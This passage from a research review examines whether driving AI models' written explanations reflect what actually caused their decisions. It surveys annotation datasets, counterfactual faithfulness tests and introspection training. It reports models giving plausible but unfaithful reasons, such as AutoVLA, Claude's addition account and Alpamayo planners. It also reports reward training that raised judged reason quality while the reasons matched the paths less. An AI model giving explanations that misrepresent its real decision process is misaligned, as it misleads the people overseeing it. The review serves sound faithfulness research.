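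The best-known reply comes from the psychologists Ericsson and Simon. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes their 1984 defence of verbal reports as "a rich source of data". They distinguished saying what is on one's mind during a task from explaining one's behaviour afterwards, and trusted the first much more. This supports recording drivers live instead of interviewing them after the trip, but gives less support to a "because" that an annotator adds to the driver's remarks. Talking may also change the driving, since someone who has just said "pedestrian on the left" may be quicker to brake for that pedestrian.

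Researchers could measure what commentary adds by showing the same clips to onlookers without sound and counting how often their reasons differ from those based on the commentary. A large difference would suggest that SAX records the driver's reason more accurately than BDD-X does, but it would not be evidence of what causes a trained model's action.

### Fixing the moment of decision

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model and the Chain of Causation labels used to train it. The labels come from onlookers, both human and machine, who follow detailed rules. The paper finds three faults in earlier datasets, with examples from DRAMA and two others:

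- **Vague behaviour:** the text does not state a driving decision. One caption describes a person pushing a trolley towards the car and ends "Please be cautious".
- **Superficial reasons:** the text mentions things like sunny weather or a wide road that had no direct effect on the driving.
- **Causal confusion:** the annotator has watched the whole clip and names something that had not yet happened. If the car slows down at second four and a pedestrian steps out at second six, the pedestrian cannot be the reason.

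To prevent causal confusion, the researchers choose a keyframe, the moment when the driver is assumed to be deciding. Each sample includes the two seconds before it and the six seconds after. When the driver reacts to an event, the keyframe is usually about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. For a stop at a traffic light, it is half a second before the car starts to slow or when the light turns yellow or red, whichever is later. For slower decisions, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes, annotators mark a range of frames.

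Human annotators then work in two stages, with a tool that separates earlier from later footage. They first use the two seconds before the keyframe to list anything that might influence the driver. They then use all eight seconds to discard illegal or unsafe driving and identify the first decision after the keyframe. They can choose at most one of seven decisions about speed and at most one of eight about steering. The reason they write may refer only to causes on their list, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant. A second annotator checks every label, and auditors review 10% to 20% of them.

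These rules exclude the pedestrian at second six, but annotators still know what the car did when they choose the reason from their list. The half-second margin is also short. If a driver takes a full second to brake, something that appears 0.7 seconds before the braking is early enough to be listed but too late to have caused it.

Some of the decisions also imply a cause. "Lead obstacle following" means keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, and "stop for static constraints" covers red lights and stop lines. An annotator who has chosen one of these has largely chosen the reason too. The clip selection rules have the same problem, since they sort clips into scenarios such as "stop for the lead vehicle".

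### The nearest cause

When several things could explain a decision, the quality checks favour the immediate cause. If a car is not first in the queue at a red light, the stopped car ahead counts as the reason, rather than the light. Annotators who would have disagreed about such a clip should now agree, but only because they follow the same convention. A driver who saw the light from far away and was already slowing down gets the same label as one who braked when the car in front did.

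This convention would reverse the result for the two hypothetical controllers discussed earlier. Controller A brakes only for stopped cars and controller B only for red lights. Suppose a text generator has learned to name the stopped car whenever there is one, and the light otherwise:

| Clips | What is ahead | Generated reason | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Red light and stopped car | Car | Stops, reason true | Stops, reason false |
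| 5 | Red light only | Light | Drives on | Stops, reason true |
| 5 | Stopped car only | Car | Stops, reason true | Drives on |

The stated reason is now true for all 95 of A's stops but only 5 of B's. With the earlier labels, it was true for 5 of A's and all 95 of B's. The controllers have not changed, so a better rule for describing human driving has changed only which controller the text happens to fit.

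Machines write most of the Chain of Causation labels. The dataset has 700,000 video segments, and *Alpamayo-R1* puts the human-verified share at about 10%. For the rest, a program finds the frames in which the car's motion changes, for example from a steady speed to gentle braking. A vision-language model such as GPT-5 then writes the label from inputs that include the video at two frames per second and the car's path. The model is prompted to look for causes in the first two seconds and to use the other six to identify the decision. If the model receives all eight seconds at once, this instruction is a weaker safeguard than the human annotators' separate stages.

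The researchers also used GPT-5 to grade machine-written labels on 2,000 samples. It answered true-or-false questions about the decision, the causal factors and the link between them, and its grades matched human grades 92% of the time. On causal relationships, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form text. The structured labels are probably somewhat better, but they had an advantage because their format requires the decision and causes that the questions cover. GPT-5 may also overlook mistakes of the kind it tends to make.

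The Chain of Causation rules mainly improve the record of one of the three possible causes, the annotator's inference. They probably also bring that record closer to the driver's reason by excluding events that happened too late to have influenced the driver.

### Asking "why are you going to steer?"

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 nine-second recordings from Germany. Most show less common situations, including road closures, snow and overtaking at more than 100 km/h, where a stock reason is less likely to fit.

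The annotators were self-driving researchers from Spain, China and Germany. They could speak or type in their mother tongue or another language they were fluent in, and their explanations were in English, Spanish and Chinese. Wagner and colleagues wanted to capture the annotators' most intuitive reasoning and a range of cultural backgrounds.

Each annotator was given an instruction such as "use the right lane" and first described what they noticed in the video. They then answered four questions about speed and steering, covering the next three seconds and the two seconds after that. One question was "why are you going to steer slightly to the right?", and the sample answer was to change lanes smoothly. Because speed and steering had separate questions, one reason didn't have to cover both. Although the questions were addressed to "you", the annotators were explaining a recorded drive by an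 expert driver, much as the BDD-X workers explained a stranger's driving.

The questions also include a description of what the car is about to do, which can be misleading. Software classifies each action from the recorded path. Above 60 km/h, an average acceleration of up to 1.2 metres per second squared counts as maintaining speed. A car that accelerates at 1 metre per second squared gains about 11 km/h in three seconds, yet the annotator would have to explain why it is maintaining speed. At these speeds, moving 30 centimetres to the left counts as steering slightly left, though the driver may have drifted within her lane without deciding to steer.

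Annotators can usually give some explanation. Nisbett and Wilson observed that people fluently explain their own behaviour when asked, and argued that this fluency does not come from direct access to the causes. KITScenes LongTail therefore gives a fuller record of how people from several countries explain driving, but it may not show more accurately why the driver acted.

### Statements that a program can check

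*VeriDrive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) replaces much of the free text with statements that a program can compare with existing annotations. Language models fill in a record for each scene, with separate entries for the objects present, their future positions, and the recorded driver's action and path. The record also includes an alternative path and what would have happened if the driver had taken it.

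A program works out those consequences by checking whether the car would have overlapped with another road user, left the drivable area or entered a part of the road controlled by a red light. Another entry then revises the intention behind the alternative path. If the record refers to an object, the nuScenes annotations must contain an object of the same category within a metre of the stated position. Records that fail a check go back for correction, and only those that pass are used for training.

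In the case of a red light and a stopped car, one alternative would be to keep driving at the same speed. The program would find that the car hits the stopped vehicle and also enters the junction on red. The record can include both problems, so nobody has to choose between them. The program assumes that other road users would have moved as they did in the recording, which is reasonable for a stopped car but less reasonable for a driver who could have braked or swerved.

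After correction, 99.1% of the records had valid object references, 96.4% had consequences that matched the program's, and 91.2% had a revised intention that matched what the recorded driver did. The last check favours text that leads to the known action, so passing it is weak evidence that the stated reason is correct.

VeriDrive establishes that keeping the same speed would have been dangerous. That is a fact about the scene, so strictly speaking VeriDrive does not record any of the three causes. The driver may have stopped because of the danger, or because her passenger wanted to get out. Zhang and colleagues state that their checks do not establish whether an explanation is faithful.

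The same limit applies to a model trained on these records. In test runs without the annotations as input, the planner's statements about consequences agreed with the checking program every time. This is an impressive result for describing traffic, but the planner could still choose its path on other grounds. DriveLM's simulated half has a similar limit.

### Can better reasons make a model decide better?

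Labels that state a cause might still help the model make decisions for the right reasons. A network that learns only to copy braking can rely on a clue such as the dashboard's brake indicator. If it must also learn to write "because a pedestrian is crossing", it needs features that detect pedestrians, and its path planner may come to use them. An accurate label would then help shape the model's decisions, even though it was not evidence about them when the annotator wrote it.

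The driving results in *Alpamayo-R1* give this argument some support. The researchers fine-tuned the same base model in three ways: to predict the path alone, to name the car's actions first, or to give a Chain of Causation reason first. The table shows the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths over about six seconds. The models have 0.5 billion or 3 billion parameters, and some also receive the planned route.

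| Test scenes and model | Path only | Actions, then path | Reason, then path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary scenes, 3 billion, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Challenging scenes, 0.5 billion, with route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The version that gives a reason has the lowest error in every row, and its advantage is largest in the challenging scenes, where its error is almost 13% lower than with the path alone. Naming the actions accounts for about half of that gain. The rest could come from learning which object matters, or just from describing the scene in more detail. Training another version on text that lists the same objects without calling any of them a cause would help separate these two possibilities.

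When the model drove in 75 simulated scenarios, training with reasons reduced the share that ended with the car off the road from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a change well within the margin of error. The average distance between at-fault incidents barely changed.

VeriDrive's results support the same conclusion. Adding the objects' future positions, the checked consequences and the revised intention to a planner's training reduced its average path error from 0.39 to 0.33 metres and its collision rate from 0.36% to 0.24%. The checked consequences reduced path error the most, so a planner can evidently benefit from learning what would happen if it drove differently. The test was open-loop, so it could not show how well the planner would recover from its own mistakes.

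So training on better reasons may be worthwhile for the driving alone, but lower error does not show that a model acts for the reason it gives. Wagner and colleagues found that two successors, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, planned about as well when their written reasoning was hidden from the part that produces the path. Any benefit from the labels may therefore come from what the network learned in training, not from the sentence it writes before a manoeuvre.

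*Alpamayo-R1* warns that a model fine-tuned on these labels may memorize common patterns of reasoning, name causes that are not in the scene, or give reasons that contradict its own path. In one sample, the fine-tuned model mentioned the wet road and smooth traffic, the kind of background detail the labelling rules were meant to exclude. It also failed to mention construction barriers that required it to move right.

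The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it when another model graded its reasons as close to the reference reasons. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between the stated reasons and the planned paths fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Agreement improved only when they added a separate reward for it.

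## Tests that compare the stated reason with what moved the model

A researcher can test whether a red light made a model stop by changing the light in the image and checking whether the model still stops. If the model writes its reason before planning, the researcher can instead keep the image, replace the written reason, and check whether the planned path changes to match. Researchers can also trace the decision through the network's internal activations.

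DriveBench blacked out the whole image, which is too coarse a test to isolate one cause of the model's output. The BDD-X model ties its text to the controller's attention, which only narrows down where a cause could be.

### Changing what the explanation names

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) automates the test on images. A vision-language model answers a question about a picture and then explains its answer. A language model picks up to two visible things that the explanation relies on, and an image editor changes them one after the other. In one DriveLM scene, the editor turned a red light green and then replaced a car in the junction with a bicycle.

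After each edit, the model answers and explains again. It scores 1 if a language model judges that both the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited picture, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark has 300 image-question pairs, 80 of them from DriveLM. These are the average scores on the DriveLM pairs:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.651 | 0.54–0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.648 | 0.53–0.76 |
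| Pixtral-12B | 0.559 | 0.42–0.70 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.547 | 0.44–0.65 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.535 | 0.42–0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.472 | 0.34–0.61 |

Even the best-scoring model fails about a third of the time, though the intervals are too wide to rank the models. The scoring seems reasonably sound. Two people agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic score matched them on 83 of those 88. But the scores depend on which language model picks the edits and judges the results. Replacing Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2 in that role lowered Gemini's score on the whole benchmark from about 0.60 to 0.54.

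Across the benchmark, explanations usually did worse than answers. After the first edit, Gemma3-27B's answer matched the edited image 62% of the time and its explanation 46%. Models sometimes corrected the answer but still cited something that was no longer in the image.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a model can pass with an unchanged answer if something else in the picture still supports it. Controller A, for example, brakes only for stopped cars, but its explanation gives the red light as the reason. If the editor turns the light green, A still stops, and its explanation may now mention the car. Both outputs fit the new picture, so A passes even though its original explanation was false.

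Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) described an earlier, stricter version of the test in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. Altering anything described as decisive in an explanation had to change the output. That rule would catch controller A, but it would also fail a model that sensibly stops for either a red light or a stopped car. In the newer paper, Ding and colleagues say that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency.

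The test used six general-purpose models as released, without training them on any driving explanations. The scores are therefore little evidence of what a model learns from DriveLM's answers. The models also only answered questions, so the test did not examine a planned path.

In a small fine-tuning study with 48 DriveLM images, Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B how many wheel axles a vehicle had. Before fine-tuning, the model was right 69.0% of the time on the original images and 34.5% on edited versions, where its loss was four times as high. Neither percentage is possible for 48 single answers, but both would fit a subset of 29. During fine-tuning, the model's attention became more concentrated on the axles in the held-out examples shown. However, the consistency test was not repeated afterwards, and the training answers were numbers rather than reasons, so it is unknown whether training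 on edited scenes makes explanations more faithful.

### Changing the text and measuring the path

Manalu and colleagues tested four driving models that write reasoning before they plan. They replaced each model's reasoning with an altered version, kept the images the same, and measured how far the planned path shifted. Any rewording might shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. The tests used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, an Nvidia dataset.

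The table gives the average shift in metres. For comparison, the last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Decision rewritten as a different one | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
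| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more when the text is removed than when its meaning is changed. Replacing ORION's decision with a different one changed its path no more than paraphrasing the decision did.

Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its text has almost no effect, which fits Wagner and colleagues' finding that it plans about as well when its reasoning is hidden. Yet a contrary decision moves the path by 0.64 metres on average and by 2.1 metres at the end, so the text can evidently mislead the model even though the model doesn't need it to plan.

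Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because the largest content effect in Alpamayo 1.5 is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That standard is harsh, since one sentence should not matter as much as everything the cameras record. Two metres is more than half the width of a typical lane, so I would call the link partial for this model. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that text had less influence on the models it tested. In the same scene, text calling for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration led to nearly identical paths, as long as the model had either the images or the car's recent motion.

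Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, in 425 cases from PhysicalAI-AV. The models' new text no longer cited the missing object, but the path did not always change to match the text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With an object erased, its text gave another vehicle as the reason to nudge left, but its path stayed about the same. The paper does not count such cases.

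The researchers then checked whether each path ended on the side that the unedited text had named. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's did in 71 of 155 PhysicalAI-AV scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance. The measurement may explain part of the low Alpamayo rates, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started, and the Alpamayo examples in the paper are mostly small nudges.

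AutoVLA is the clearest example of how an explanation can be consistent but unfaithful. Its text and path agree on direction 93% of the time on DriveLM, yet inserting a decision from another scene moves the path only about a centimetre more than inserting a paraphrase does. The text and path may agree because both follow the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives as input. A test that checked only for agreement would overestimate how much the text affects the path.

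The two Alpamayo models learned from Chain of Causation labels, most of which were machine-written. Manalu and colleagues do not state who wrote the reasons that AutoVLA and ORION learned from. Their results on DriveLM scenes are relevant to any planner that takes its own text as input, including DriveLM-Agent, but they don't measure how DriveLM's annotations affected these models. The object-removal test could not use DriveLM because most DriveLM samples lack a single removable object that the model would name as its reason.

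Editing the text would also be pointless for ADAPT or the 2018 BDD-X model, because their controllers never receive it. Researchers would have to edit the video instead.

Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, asked general-purpose models whether to overtake a cyclist, and added human reasons such as safety and efficiency to the prompt. The added reasons moved the decisions towards what experts recommended, though the models responded unevenly to changes in the situation. Like DriveLM's pedestrian questions, this test shows that a model can act on a reason someone supplies, but not that it acts on the reasons it gives.

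### Pinocchio: rewarding consistent reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) first looked at whether better driving comes with better reasons. On 200 samples, an annotator compared the text Alpamayo produced before and after reinforcement learning. The training often made the path more accurate even when the text had not changed or had become worse.

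They then built a critic, Pinocchio, which checks five links in a planner's output:

- Does the scene description fit the image?
- Does the justification follow from the description?
- Does the stated decision follow from the justification?
- Does the path carry out the decision?
- Does the path fit the justification?

Four people rated these links in 100 samples. Their agreement was only moderate, from 0.48 for the first link to 0.69 for the third on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the majority verdict 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link, so the researchers used it to label 40,000 samples. They trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce those labels.

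The table shows how planners did on about 20,000 German driving scenes. An output counts as consistent only if all five links hold.

| Training | Consistent outputs | Path error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Then rewarded for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Then rewarded for matching reference reasons | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Then rewarded for accurate paths and by Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 |

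Pinocchio's reward greatly improved consistency but slightly reduced accuracy. Gemini wrote the planner's training reasons, labelled the critic's data and judged the final outputs, so part of the consistency gain may come from the planner learning to give the kind of reason Gemini rates highly.

Gemini also wrote those reasons with access to the driven path and the car's speed over the next six seconds, under instructions not to mention either in the justification. The text therefore reads as if it were based on the scene alone. BDD-X has the same hindsight problem, but here the instructions remove the signs of it from the text.

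The researchers also added hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 images. In 7.6% of scenes, the Pinocchio-trained planner responded to the hazard in both its text and its path, and the two agreed. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6%. The difference is about five scenes versus three, though Foutter and colleagues describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

They acknowledge that a planner can write a fully consistent explanation and still compute its path some other way. They treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness, but even that seems doubtful to me. If the model braked because of the dashboard's brake indicator, a critic might well reject an explanation that faithfully said so.

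A critic like this could still be useful with the human-written datasets because it compares the text with the action. But it would accept the red light as controller A's reason whenever the light is red and A stops.

### Addition by one method, explained by another

The clearest parallel outside driving is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95.

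When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That is a correct way to add. The model had plenty of human text showing how people explain addition, but that text did not describe the pathways its own network had developed. A driving model that learns explanations from BDD-X is in much the same position.

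### Training on a model's own measured causes

Researchers have started training language models on accurate descriptions of what influenced the models' outputs. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o random preferences by fine-tuning it on example choices, such as which of two flats to buy. The examples never stated how much weight each feature carried. The weights the model reported when asked correlated at 0.54 with those inferred from its choices. Training it on correct reports for half of the choice types raised the correlation to 0.74 on the other half.

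The training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71. However, the target text contained the weights the researchers had tried to instil, which differed slightly from those the model had learned.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained models to predict whether the answer would change.

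| Model making the prediction | Exactly right about Qwen3-8B | Exactly right about Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 63.8% |
| The same model as the target, untrained | 8.9% | 8.1% |

Each model predicts its own behavior better than the other model predicts it. If training had taught only general facts about how hints work, the better predictor should have been more accurate in both columns. This is good evidence that each model uses something about itself to make its predictions.

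Training can change the behaviour that the labels describe. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations can still match its new behaviour. They trained models on explanations of the models' earlier behaviour, with a penalty for drifting away from it. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

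It is less clear how much such training helps with new kinds of questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their answers, and found that the models also improved on questions with hints.

A model's report about its internal state can be accurate without depending on that state. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to state the activation of one of their own neurons. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often did not reflect the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to infer the value from other signals that usually accompany it.

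Adding overwritten values to the training data fixed most of this, but the skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training. A driving model could take the same shortcut by learning which causes usually go with which scenes.

### What a driving version would contain, and its cost

An equivalent driving dataset would record what a particular model does when someone changes each possible cause, separately and together. For the junction with a red light and a stopped car, that means four versions of the clip. The last row gives the sentence that each controller's text generator would learn:

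| Version of the clip | Controller A | Controller B | A controller that stops for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Car erased | Drives on | Stops | Stops |
| Light turned green | Stops | Drives on | Stops |
| Both changed | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Target text | "because the car ahead has stopped" | "because the light is red" | "because of the light and the car, either of which would be enough" |

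The dataset would also need versions with a different recorded speed or route, since speed and route can affect the plan without appearing in the image. These versions would take almost no work to make.

Editing the video is the expensive part. To erase 425 objects, Manalu and colleagues needed 3,246 single-frame object outlines, which people reviewed and corrected, or between seven and eight per object. At that rate, changing two objects in each of BDD-X's 26,228 actions would take about 400,000 outlines. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each and earned $20 an hour, the checking would take about 3,300 hours and cost around $67,000.

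Computing would add much less. Making three altered versions of every action would take about 500 hours on one graphics processor, at three seconds per edited frame. Running the driving model on them would take about a day, at one second per run. These are rough guesses. BDD-X's actions last about ten seconds each, so editing enough frames for smooth video could multiply the computing cost several times.

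Some clips would also drop out because their edits failed. In EDCT-Bench, a second attempt fixed only about a fifth of the edits that had failed the first check. Crowded junctions would probably lose the most clips, and those are the scenes with several possible causes.

The same edited videos could be used to test many driving models, because only the last step, running the model, changes from one model to the next. A simulator would take even less work, because the researchers could delete the car before rendering the scene and would have no outlines to check. DriveLM's simulated half already logs which objects mattered to its rule-based driver. However, a network may respond to different things in real images than in simulated ones.

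The trained text generator would then need a test like the one by Tang and colleagues. Researchers could overwrite the controller's internal signal for the stopped car without changing the video. If the controller drives on but the text still gives the car as a reason for stopping, the generator is basing its explanation on the scene rather than on the controller's internal signal.
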